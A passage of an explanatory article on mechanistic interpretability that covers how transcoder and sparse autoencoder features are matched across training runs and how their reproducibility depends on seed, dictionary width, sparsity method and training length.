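# How transcoder features depend on random seed, dictionary size and training data

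## What is a transcoder feature, and when do two dictionaries contain the same one?

A transcoder is a wide neural network trained to imitate one layer of a language model while using only a few of its units at a time. Researchers use transcoders in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour. The units of the original layer are often hard to interpret, but many of the transcoder's units, called features, have a plain meaning, such as "this token is part of a Polish surname". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) similarly breaks the model's internal vectors into features. Retraining either kind of network from a different random starting point produces partly different features. Measuring this difference requires a definition of a feature and a rule for deciding when two features are the same, and the choice of rule can change the result.

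### Neurons, and why they are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each. Each vector passes through a stack of blocks. In each block, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the outputs of all earlier parts of the model. This running sum is called the residual stream.

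Most current open models use a gated MLP, which Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, write as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big).$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\sigma$ is a smooth function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. Each neuron corresponds to one row of $W_{\text{gate}}$, the same row of $W_{\text{up}}$ and the matching column of $W_{\text{down}}$. Its activation is $\sigma$ of the dot product of $x$ with its $W_{\text{gate}}$ row, multiplied by the dot product of $x$ with its $W_{\text{up}}$ row. The neuron multiplies its column by this activation and adds the result to the output. In Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google with four billion parameters, $x$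 has 2,560 entries and each MLP has 10,240 neurons.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units of analysis. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Hosokawa, Kawakami et al., 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds strongly to both Japanese city names and gene names. How polysemantic a neuron looks depends on which of its activations one examines. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten text excerpts for each of two units and asked it which unit an eleventh excerpt belonged to. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came from the units' strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range of activations. A neuron's strongest activations may therefore be easy to interpret even when its typical activations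 mix unrelated things.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

An SAE and a transcoder have the same two-step form. In the version with the simplest nonlinearity,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder vector of feature $i$, and its dot product with the input, plus a bias, sets how strongly the feature fires. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder vector, which the feature adds to the output in proportion to its activation $z_i$. A feature is this pair of vectors together with its bias, and the full set of features that one network has learned is its dictionary.

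What separates the two networks is the target. An SAE has to give back its own input, and a transcoder has to predict what the MLP would output for that input:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \|x-\hat{y}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{transcoder}} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x)-\hat{y}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The squared term measures error. The other term penalizes the sum of all activations, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The change of target changes what a feature describes. An SAE feature represents something present in a vector, and its encoder and decoder refer to the same place in the model. A transcoder feature represents a step of computation. Its encoder vector refers to the MLP's input and its decoder vector refers to the MLP's output, so the feature describes what to add to the output when the input contains a particular pattern.

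Others had proposed the idea, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed and tested it in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. They examined 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE on the same layer of Pythia-410M, a small open language model, without knowing which network each feature came from. They found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the SAE's. Imitating the MLP did not make the features harder to interpret, at least in this small sample, which the researchers judged themselves.

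A dictionary's width is the number of features it has, and its L0 is the average number of features active on a token. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined two of the transcoders that Google has released for Gemma 3 4B. The sparser one has a width of 262,144, about a hundred features for each dimension of its input vector, and an L0 of 47 at the layer two-thirds of the way up the model. On a typical token, more than 99.9% of its features are inactive.

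Researchers enforce this sparsity in three main ways. Suppose four features have the values 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5 on a token before the nonlinearity.

- *ReLU with L1* sets the negative value to zero and leaves three features on. During training, the penalty $\lambda\|z\|_1$ charges for their total of 4.6, which pushes weak activations towards zero over time.
- *TopK* keeps the $k$ largest values. With $k=2$ it keeps 3.0 and 1.2, and it needs no penalty.
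- *JumpReLU* learns a separate threshold for each feature and passes a value on unchanged if it exceeds the threshold. With thresholds of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.3 for the first three features, 3.0 and 0.4 survive and 1.2 does not.

TopK fixes L0 in advance. With the other two, L0 depends on training, and researchers adjust the penalty until they get the value they want. JumpReLU also needs a penalty. The one in Shabalin and Piotrowski's training runs levels off as an activation grows, so increasing an already strong activation adds little to the penalty.

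### From features to circuits

A circuit is a set of features, with weighted connections between them, that accounts for a model's behaviour on some input or task. Transcoders make these weights easy to compute, which is the main reason Dunefsky and colleagues built them.

Suppose that feature $i$ belongs to the transcoder of layer $l$ and feature $i'$ to that of a later layer $l'$. When $i$ fires, it adds its activation times its decoder vector to the residual stream. Because later blocks only add to the stream, that vector is still part of the sum when it reaches layer $l'$, where the encoder of $i'$ takes a dot product with the whole sum. The part of this dot product that comes directly from feature $i$ is

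$$z^{(l,i)}(x)\,\big(f_{\text{dec}}^{(l,i)}\cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{(l',i')}\big),$$

the source's activation times the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. Only the activation depends on the text. The dot product is a property of the two dictionaries and holds for every input. To find a circuit, one starts from a feature of interest, ranks the earlier features by this quantity, keeps the strongest and repeats the search from each of them. Influence can also travel from one token to another through an attention head. The head's own matrix then stands between the two vectors, which remain at either end of the path.

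SAEs do not allow this split, because a path from an SAE feature before an MLP to one after it runs through thousands of neurons, and its strength changes with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of the surname feature. An experiment on one sentence can show that this feature helped activate a later one, but not whether English surnames would have done the same, or whether the Polish surname has no such effect in some sentences.

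Feature stability matters for circuits because, in this formula, a feature's encoder vector determines all its incoming edges and its decoder vector determines all its outgoing edges. If either vector is slightly different in a retrained transcoder, all the edges it determines change, even if the feature still responds to the same kind of text.

### Pairing the features of two dictionaries

Feature 500 of one dictionary has no special relation to feature 500 of another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, make the point with a shuffled copy: reorder the rows of an SAE's encoder at random, reorder the columns of its decoder to fit, and the new SAE computes exactly the same function with exactly the same features, although its weight matrices look nothing like the old ones. If $P$ is the matrix that does the reordering,

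$$W_{\text{dec}}P^{\top}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(P\,W_{\text{enc}}\,x + P\,b_{\text{enc}}) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

The same holds for a transcoder. In a ReLU network, features can also be rescaled without changing the output. For example, doubling a feature's encoder vector and bias while halving its decoder vector leaves its contribution the same. Many training recipes rule out this rescaling by fixing the length of every decoder vector at one. Without this constraint, the dot products in the edge formula depend on an arbitrary scale, and edges from two dictionaries are comparable only after rescaling.

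Any comparison therefore starts by finding each feature's most likely counterpart in the other dictionary. (Crosscoders avoid this step by learning one dictionary for both models at once.) The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, and it does not depend on their length.

Paulo and Belrose use the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other so that the average cosine over all pairs is as high as possible. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, use a simpler rule that matches each feature to the one with the highest cosine, even if another feature has the same match. The two methods can disagree. Suppose dictionary A has the decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6),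 and dictionary B has (0.96, 0.28) and (0, 1). Both features of A are closest to the first feature of B, with cosines of 0.96 and 0.94, so the best-cosine rule finds a good match for each but doesn't show that B has one feature where A has two. The Hungarian algorithm can't use the same feature of B twice, so it pairs A's second feature with (0, 1), at a cosine of only 0.6. A researcher who requires 0.7 would record that feature as missing from B, even though its cosine with B's first feature is 0.94.

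Large dictionaries seldom produce such conflicts. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced the best-cosine rule with Hungarian matching on SAEs for GPT-2, the two sets of matched features had an overlap of 0.978 (the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either). Paulo and Belrose found that the two rules matched almost the same share of features. The best-cosine rule takes less compute and is safe for counting how many features have a counterpart. Hungarian matching is better for claims about a particular feature's counterpart, such as those made when overlaying two circuits.

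The choice of summary statistic can mislead more than the choice of matching rule. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three statistics: the average of the best cosines, the fraction of features whose best cosine exceeds 0.7, and a stricter count that also involves the encoder. An average of 0.7 could mean that every feature has a mediocre match, or that 60% have a perfect one and the rest have almost none. The paper's first two statistics also use the absolute value of the cosine, so a decoder vector and its exact opposite count as a match, even though two such features push the model in opposite directions because activations are never negative.

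#### Decoder alone, or encoder and decoder

Many SAE studies compare only decoder vectors, which can match features that fire on different inputs. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) copied SAEs trained on vision models and shuffled the encoder vectors among the features in each copy, leaving the decoder vectors in place. Each feature in the copy still has a perfect match by decoder cosine, but it now fires on the wrong parts of the image. Li then tested whether removing a feature from the model's computation changed the model's output in nearly the same way as separately removing its match. None of the 640 pairs in the altered copies passed.

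Paulo and Belrose guard against this by running the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on encoder vectors and once on decoder vectors. They call a feature shared if both runs assign it the same counterpart and both cosines reach 0.7, and they call it an orphan otherwise. For transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski use a slightly looser rule, which requires only that some feature in the second dictionary have encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 with the original feature. Checking both vectors matters more for transcoders than for SAEs because a transcoder feature's two vectors refer to different places in the model and each controls a different set of edges, so a match based only on decoder vectors leaves every incoming edge unchecked.

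Even the double requirement does not guarantee that two features do the same thing. Li trained five ordinary SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings, matched their features with the Hungarian algorithm and ran the removal test on 2,560 pairs per setting. Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the setting. Every pair with either cosine at 0.7 or below failed, so for these SAEs the requirement excluded no pair that passed the test. But in the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 also failed. The SAEs in that setting were unusually dense, with about 550 features active on each token. Sparser SAEs did better, and in the best setting 1,790 of the 2,016 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 passed.

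#### Matching by what features respond to

Another approach compares features' activations instead of their weights. *Towards Universality* (2024) applies it to SAEs on two models of different architecture, Pythia and Mamba. The paper records every feature's activation on a million tokens of web text and pairs each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature whose activations correlate with it most strongly. Correlation is the natural tool whenever the underlying models differ, because a direction in one model's vectors has no meaning in the other's, so cosines between them would be useless.

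A correlation score ignores the decoder. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that neither decoder similarity nor activation similarity constrains the other. Two SAEs can both reconstruct their input perfectly and contain a pair of features with identical decoder vectors that never fire together, or a pair with perpendicular decoder vectors that always fires together. The second pair would count as the same feature under a correlation score, although its members contribute entirely different things to the reconstruction.

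The two measures also react differently to feature splitting, where one dictionary has several narrow features in place of a single broad one in the other. In an idealised case from Suvorikova and colleagues, the narrow features keep the broad feature's decoder vector and divide its inputs among themselves. Each narrow feature then has a decoder cosine of exactly 1 with the broad feature, but its activation similarity is the square root of its share of the broad feature's energy (the mean of the squared activation). This similarity is 0.71 after an even two-way split and 0.5 after an even four-way split. At a threshold of 0.7, decoder matching therefore finds four perfect counterparts after the four-way split, while activation matching finds none. Suvorikova and colleagues instead let a feature's energy spread over several counterparts and report the fractions. In one pair of SAEs for a tiny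 story-writing model, two features both responded to words such as "mom" and "dad". About 99% of the first feature's energy went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second feature's total, so the second feature covered the first and a good deal more.

Scores computed from activations also depend on the text. With five fixed SAEs on the story model, Suvorikova and colleagues measured 2.6% more disagreement on documents about families than on documents about animals. Roughly a third of that gap came from changes in which features fired together, and the rest from changes in how much energy each feature carried. On three larger models, with ten seeds each, the gap was not clearly different from zero. The effect looks modest for common features. It is more of a concern for rare ones, because the correlation for a feature that fires only a handful of times in the sample is based on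 very little data.

The choice of similarity measure may matter less for ranking training methods than these cases suggest. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) matched features between dictionaries for CLIP, an image-and-text model, first by decoder cosine and then by average activation on each of 50,000 images, and ranked the methods in the same order both times. This agreement is only weak evidence about any single pair of features, because averaging over an image hides which part of it a feature responded to.

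### How close is close enough?

The usual threshold for a match is a cosine of 0.7. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) each have length one, and their dot product is 0.8, so their cosine is 0.8 and the angle between them is about 37 degrees. They match at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.9.

A cosine of 0.7 between two features would be common by chance in two dimensions, but is very unlikely to occur by chance in the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B. The cosine of two random directions in $d$ dimensions varies around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, here about 0.02, and the largest of $N$ such cosines is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln N/d}$. For a dictionary of 262,144 random vectors, that is about 0.1. Trained features are not random, and two dictionaries that fit the same activations will both have many features near the directions most common in those activations. The largest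 cosine between unrelated features is therefore probably higher than 0.1, but it would have to be seven times higher to reach 0.7.

Two features can be far more similar than chance would predict without being interchangeable. Suppose the two vectors above are the decoder vectors of matched features from two runs. Both features fire with activation 5 on some token, and a later feature has the encoder vector (0.6, −0.8). The edge from the first feature is 5 × 0.6 = 3, while the edge from its match is 5 × (0.48 − 0.48) = 0. A connection that looks important in one circuit is therefore absent from the other, even though the features at its source are matched.

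Li's work gives a more general form of this. If $c$ is the decoder cosine of two matched features, $\rho$ the cosine of their activations over many tokens and $r$ the ratio of their overall activation strengths, then the squared difference between what they add to the layer, relative to the squared size of what the first one adds, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

For two features that fire identically, $r$ and $\rho$ are both 1 and the expression becomes $2-2c$. A cosine of 0.8 gives 0.4, and a cosine of 0.7 gives 0.6. Li's bound for a successful substitution was 0.25, which requires a cosine of at least 0.875 even in this ideal case. Consistent with this, Li found that thresholds of 0.71 for the encoder and 0.96 for the decoder best predicted the removal test. Those thresholds were fitted on vision SAEs, but the algebra applies unchanged to transcoders, because their features also contribute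 an activation times a decoder vector.

A threshold of 0.7 also does not always fall in a natural gap between high and low cosines. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, the cosines of matched features form a high cluster and a low one, and any threshold between them gives similar counts. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder features with the MLP's own neurons and found that the value separating close matches from the rest ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 across transcoders. The choice of threshold can change the counts considerably. In a TopK transcoder of 32,000 features on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the share of neurons matched by the decoder vector of at least one feature is 86% at a threshold of 0.5, 78% at 0.7 and 56% at 0.9. With 256,000 features, the shares are 96%, 93% and 86%, so the increase from the larger dictionary is 15 points at 0.7 but 30 points at 0.9.

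## How many sparse autoencoder features survive a change of random seed?

The results of the two most detailed studies look incompatible. Paulo and Belrose retrained SAEs on several language models and found that 42% of the features reappeared on a small model and 30% on the largest one. Gerasimov and colleagues retrained SAEs on another small model and found that a feature reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other runs. Both studies used SAEs, not transcoders, and changed only the starting weights, keeping the data and its order the same. Shuffling the data between runs as well might reduce the agreement.

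### Pairs of runs on Pythia and Llama

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, a smaller model in the same family as Pythia-410M. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, the public text collection used to train Pythia. Under their double rule, which is based on both encoder and decoder vectors, two SAEs with different seeds shared 42% of their features.

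For SAEs of 131,072 features on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, 30% of features survived a change of seed. Testing much wider SAEs was impractical because one run of the Hungarian algorithm at this width took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory, according to an undated blog post from EleutherAI, the research group where both researchers work. The running time grows with the cube of the number of features. The Gemma 3 4B transcoder with 262,144 features is twice as wide.

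The same blog post gives 53% for what appears to be the same Pythia experiment, and neither the post nor the paper explains the difference. The paper's figures are the same in its January 2025 version and the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, so 42% is the number to cite. Still, this unexplained 11-point gap is a reason not to read much into small differences between overlap figures.

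Trained dictionaries keep enough of their starting weights that they can look alike just because they share a seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, began from the same seed. Balagansky and colleagues had matched features between neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think those results probably depend on the common seed. Researchers comparing dictionaries across layers or models need to check that they did not start from the same weights, or at least use a baseline that accounts for this.

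### From pairs of runs to single features

Comparing two runs cannot show whether a feature missing from one would also be missing from other runs. Paulo and Belrose therefore trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer, for a total of nine, and matched features between all 36 pairs. For each SAE, they counted the features with no counterpart in any of the other eight. On average, these made up about 35% of the dictionary.

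The share of features unmatched in all eight comparisons is far higher than chance would produce. If every feature had the same 58% chance of going unmatched in each comparison, independently of the others, that share would be $0.58^8$, or about 1%. The same features must therefore be going unmatched repeatedly. The share also fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data significantly better than one that falls to zero. The estimate of where the curve levels off is an extrapolation from only nine runs.

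Gerasimov and colleagues turned this observation into a measurement for each feature. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. Each SAE had 16,384 features, kept 64 of them active per token and saw 1 billion tokens of web text. They took one SAE as the reference and asked in how many of the other $N = 95$ each of its features had a match:

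$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(d_i^{(0)},\, d_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big].$$

Here $d_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$ in the reference SAE, and $d_j^{(k)}$ is that of feature $j$ in run $k$. The bracket is 1 if the best match in run $k$ has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and 0 otherwise. A feature with a match in 57 of the 95 other SAEs has $\hat p = 0.6$, which estimates its probability of reappearing in a new run.

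A feature is stable in their terms if $\hat p$ is at least 0.95, and unstable if it is at most 0.05. With 95 comparisons, this means a match in at least 91 runs or in no more than 4. In the main setting, 52% of features were stable, 10% were unstable and the mean of $\hat p$ was about 0.75. (Another table in the paper gives 45% and 8% for what looks like the same setting, so these shares are also approximate.)

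If 52% of features reappear almost always, 10% almost never, and the mean reappearance rate is 0.75, then the remaining 38% must reappear in roughly six runs out of ten. These intermediate features make up nearly a third of the matches in a typical pair of runs. A researcher who trains two SAEs and keeps only the features found in both has removed most of the unstable ones, but many of those that remain would be absent from a third run.

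### Why 30% and 75% can both be right

The mean reappearance probability is the same kind of quantity as Paulo and Belrose's shared fraction. If the reference SAE has $F$ features and $m_k$ of them have a match in run $k$, then

$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{m_k}{F}.$$

The right-hand side is the average overlap between the reference SAE and each of the other runs. The 75% is therefore comparable to the 42% and the 30%, so the gap must come from how and where the two groups measured overlap.

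One cause is the matching rule. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder vectors, while Paulo and Belrose also require the encoders to agree. Any pair that meets both requirements also meets the decoder requirement alone, so on the same SAEs the decoder-only rule gives a count at least as high. Neither paper reports the size of this difference. The choice between Hungarian and best-cosine matching hardly changes the count, so any large effect of the matching rule would have to come from the encoder requirement.

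The SAEs also differ in width. The GPT-2 SAEs had half as many features as the Pythia ones and an eighth as many as the Llama ones, and Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs overlap less between seeds, other things being equal. The base models differ too, and the SAEs were trained on the residual stream in GPT-2 but on MLP outputs in Pythia and Llama. The effect of location varies by model. When Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs at both locations, those on MLP outputs overlapped more between seeds than those on the residual stream in GPT-2 and in SmolLM, a small model from Hugging Face, but not in Pythia.

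Paulo and Belrose also trained on eight times as many tokens. Both groups found that longer training increases agreement, so the gap between the two figures would probably be wider at equal training length.

The closest comparison is from a wider survey by Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained SAEs with 32,768 features on a version of Pythia-160M whose training text was deduplicated. About 56% of the features were stable at layer 4 and 57% at layer 7. Each stable feature has a match in at least 95% of the other runs, so the mean overlap was at least 53%, even if no other feature matched. Paulo and Belrose found 42% with almost the same model and the same width, so model and width can't explain the whole difference. The looser matching rule most likely explains the rest, although the training text also differed.

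The stricter count is more relevant to circuits. The decoder-based figure measures only how often training finds the same output direction again.

### Stability depends on how the SAE enforces sparsity

Before 2025, researchers had reported much better agreement. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on GPT-2 and found that different seeds gave similar features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared equal-sized GPT-2 SAEs of this type and found that 94% of features in one had a decoder cosine similarity above 0.7 with some feature in the other.

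Paulo and Belrose suggested two reasons why their figures were lower: the earlier SAEs were smaller, and they used ReLU instead of TopK. Size is the weaker explanation, because Braun and colleagues started with 46,080 features, about 26,000 of which were still in use at the end of the run they examined most closely, and the SAEs of Leask and colleagues ranged from 768 to 98,304 features. The sparsity method has better support. In Paulo and Belrose's comparison of architectures on GPT-2, ReLU SAEs and Gated SAEs (a variant that separates the decision to fire from the strength of firing), both trained with an L1 penalty, agreed more between seeds than TopK SAEs did.

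The training target affects how well features agree across seeds. Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs to preserve the model's final output without requiring them to reconstruct the vector at their own layer. Those SAEs learned quite different features from different seeds, although the method of enforcing sparsity was the same. When the researchers added a penalty for errors in the activations of later layers, the features agreed across seeds again. Many sets of features can apparently produce the same output, and reconstructing the intermediate activations rules some of them out.

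Gerasimov and colleagues tested five sparsity methods at one layer of one model, using the same number of features for each. Two are variants of TopK. BatchTopK limits the total number of active features across a batch of tokens, so one token can use more features than another, and HierarchicalTopK trains a single dictionary to work at several values of $k$. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the model's activations that the SAE reproduces.

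| Sparsity method | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
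| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs have almost no unstable features, but they reconstruct poorly. With 62 features active, they leave 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for a TopK SAE with 64. Leask and colleagues note that one reason is the L1 penalty, which suppresses activations, including those needed for reconstruction.

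However, poor reconstruction does not fully explain the stability. The ReLU SAE with 91 active features per token and the TopK SAE with 32 reconstruct about equally well, yet 76% of the ReLU SAE's features are stable, compared with 62% of the TopK SAE's. The ReLU SAE uses nearly three times as many active features per token, though, which makes every circuit built from them larger. JumpReLU has a better tradeoff in this test. At an explained variance of 90.2%, it has a third as many unstable features as TopK, and its share of stable features is ten percentage points higher, with 93 active features per token instead of 80.

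BatchTopK and TopK give nearly the same results, so it makes little difference whether the limit on active features applies to each token or to the batch. All these shares use a cosine threshold of 0.7. A stricter threshold lowers the stable share and raises the unstable share for every method, but in a separate sweep the ReLU SAEs stayed the most stable, with JumpReLU between them and TopK.

### Active features, depth, width and training length

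Raising $k$ in a TopK SAE lowers agreement between seeds in both studies. In the table, going from 32 to 80 active features raises explained variance by four points but more than doubles the share of unstable features.

The effect of depth is less regular. Paulo and Belrose found nearly constant overlap across the middle layers of Pythia, with less in the early layers and the last one. In the survey by Gerasimov and colleagues, the share of unstable features in GPT-2 SAEs with 16,384 features fell from 22% at layer 4 to 8% at layer 7 and 3% at layer 10. On Gemma 2 2B, the share fell from 4.2% at layer 7 to 0.5% at layer 18. Gemma is by far the largest model in that survey, so a larger base model does not necessarily lead to low agreement.

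Dictionary width also has mixed effects. In Gemma, the stable share fell at all three layers as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features, consistent with the decline that Paulo and Belrose saw. But the same fourfold increase on layer 4 of GPT-2 reduced the unstable share from 22% to 9% and slightly raised the stable share. On layer 7 of Pythia, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47% as width increased, with most of the rise between the two largest widths.

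Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their main GPT-2 experiment with training budgets from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share dropped early and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share kept rising, though by less and less. Extra training thus moved features from the middle group into the stable one but left a core of features that hardly ever reappeared. These features are unlikely to be simply undertrained, because they remained even at ten times the usual budget of 1 billion tokens.

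### What the unstable features respond to, and how much they matter

Unstable features fire less often than stable ones, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% in the main GPT-2 setting. Paulo and Belrose found a similar tendency in Pythia, where the most frequently active features had counterparts in all eight other runs and the rarest had none. But rarity cannot fully explain instability, because many of the features with no counterpart fired more often than features found in every run.

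Unstable features fire less often than stable ones, which complicates any test of importance, since removing a rarely active feature usually changes little. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off $N$ randomly chosen stable features in one test and $4N$ randomly chosen unstable ones in another, and repeated the draw ten times. At the average firing rates, the unstable set accounts for about 1.6 times as many activations as the stable set ($4 \times 0.18 = 0.72$ against 0.44), so by this measure the comparison favours finding an effect of the unstable features.

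After removing features, the researchers recomputed the explained variance. They also put the reduced reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. Removing stable features did substantial damage on both measures. Removing four times as many unstable ones changed the explained variance only slightly and the prediction error modestly. This held after the researchers rescaled each reduced reconstruction to its original length, so the damage did not come merely from shortening the vectors.

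The result applies to averages over ordinary text. A feature that fires on one token in 500 has little influence on such an average, even if it is decisive on the tokens where it fires. So although the experiment shows that unstable features are not needed for most of what the SAE reconstructs, a given unstable feature may still matter for the particular prompt whose circuit someone wants to trace.

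Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model write a short explanation of each feature from examples of text that activated it. Among the reasonably accurate explanations, those for unstable features mostly concerned spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Typical unstable features responded to words beginning with "Tro" or containing "wr", while typical stable ones responded to reflexive pronouns or to negations such as "no longer". After seeing 100 labelled explanations, GPT-5 sorted another 100 into stable and unstable with 88% accuracy.

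This emphasis on spelling is strongest among features that almost never return. Features that reappear even occasionally are more likely to respond to something broader than a string of letters. Among features that reappeared in 5% to 10% of runs, the share of explanations containing "substring" dropped to 21%, and the share containing "phrase" rose to 21%.

Some features that occur in only one run still have clear meanings. Paulo and Belrose scored explanations by giving a language model 100 passages that activated a feature and 100 that did not, and asking it to tell them apart using only the explanation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the average for the Pythia SAEs was 0.72. Features shared by more of the nine SAEs scored higher on average, but many orphans also scored well. One orphan, which scored 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court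 cases. Its assigned counterpart in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to fragments of words, often in languages other than English. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for the contrast between the two scores, so it may not be typical. They take such cases as evidence that any one training run misses some interpretable features.

A control experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues weakens the case for treating a feature as real because it has a good explanation. They trained the same kind of SAE on an untrained GPT-2, whose weights were still random. The share of stable features fell sharply across a wide range of cosine thresholds, and most features were unstable. The features that recur across seeds in the ordinary GPT-2 evidently depend on what that model has learned, and not only on the SAE training procedure.

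Yet SAEs on the random model could still get high explanation scores. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2026) concludes that a high average score does not guarantee that an SAE has recovered features the model learned and uses in its computation. Text is full of regularities, and even a random network passes some of them on. So the Supreme Court feature may well track a real pattern in the text, but its score alone does not show whether Pythia uses that pattern. Instability does not settle this either, since the unstable features of different runs lie largely within the same region of activation space, which would be surprising if they were pure noise.

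## Do transcoder features depend on the seed as well?

Transcoder features also depend on the seed, and with one common training recipe most of them do not reappear in a second run. Transcoders might be expected to vary less than SAEs because they have to imitate an MLP, which computes with a fixed set of neurons that separate runs could settle on. An SAE can split a vector into any set of directions that adds up to the right total. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that some transcoder features do settle on the MLP's neurons, but that under this recipe few of the others have a counterpart in a second run.

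### Pairs of transcoders at five widths

Pairs of TopK transcoders were trained on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, about two-thirds of the way up the 34-layer model. The two transcoders in a pair differed only in their random starting weights, and each kept 64 features active per token. A feature again counts as shared only if its encoder and decoder vectors both match those of a feature in the other transcoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

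| Width | Shared features | Share of the dictionary | Share of all activations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 32k | 9,800 | 30% | 29.6% |
| 65k | 13,000 | 20% | 24.9% |
| 128k | 16,500 | 13% | 21.6% |
| 256k | 20,400 | 8% | 20.4% |
| 1M | 22,000 | 2% | 13.7% |

While the dictionary grows 32-fold, the number of shared features only a little more than doubles. Dead features, which never fire, explain almost none of the drop in the percentage of features that are shared. About 895,000 features in the widest transcoders fire, and counting only those raises their shared percentage from 2.1% to 2.5%.

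As width grows, shared features' share of activations falls more slowly than their share of the dictionary. In the 32k pair, shared features fire about as often as the others, but in the 1M pair they fire about seven times as often. Of the 64 features active on a typical token, about 19 have a counterpart at the smallest width and about 9 at the largest. If circuit nodes resembled the average active feature, six out of seven nodes at this layer would have no counterpart in a second run of the widest transcoder.

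The share of SAE features that match between seeds can also fall as SAEs get wider, even while the number of matches grows. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches between seeds for 91.8% of features in SAEs with 512 features, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. The number of matched features rose from 470 to 17,856, a 38-fold increase for a 64-fold increase in width. The widest of these SAEs also had twice as many active features per token, so width may not explain the whole decline in the share.

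### Most shared features copy a neuron

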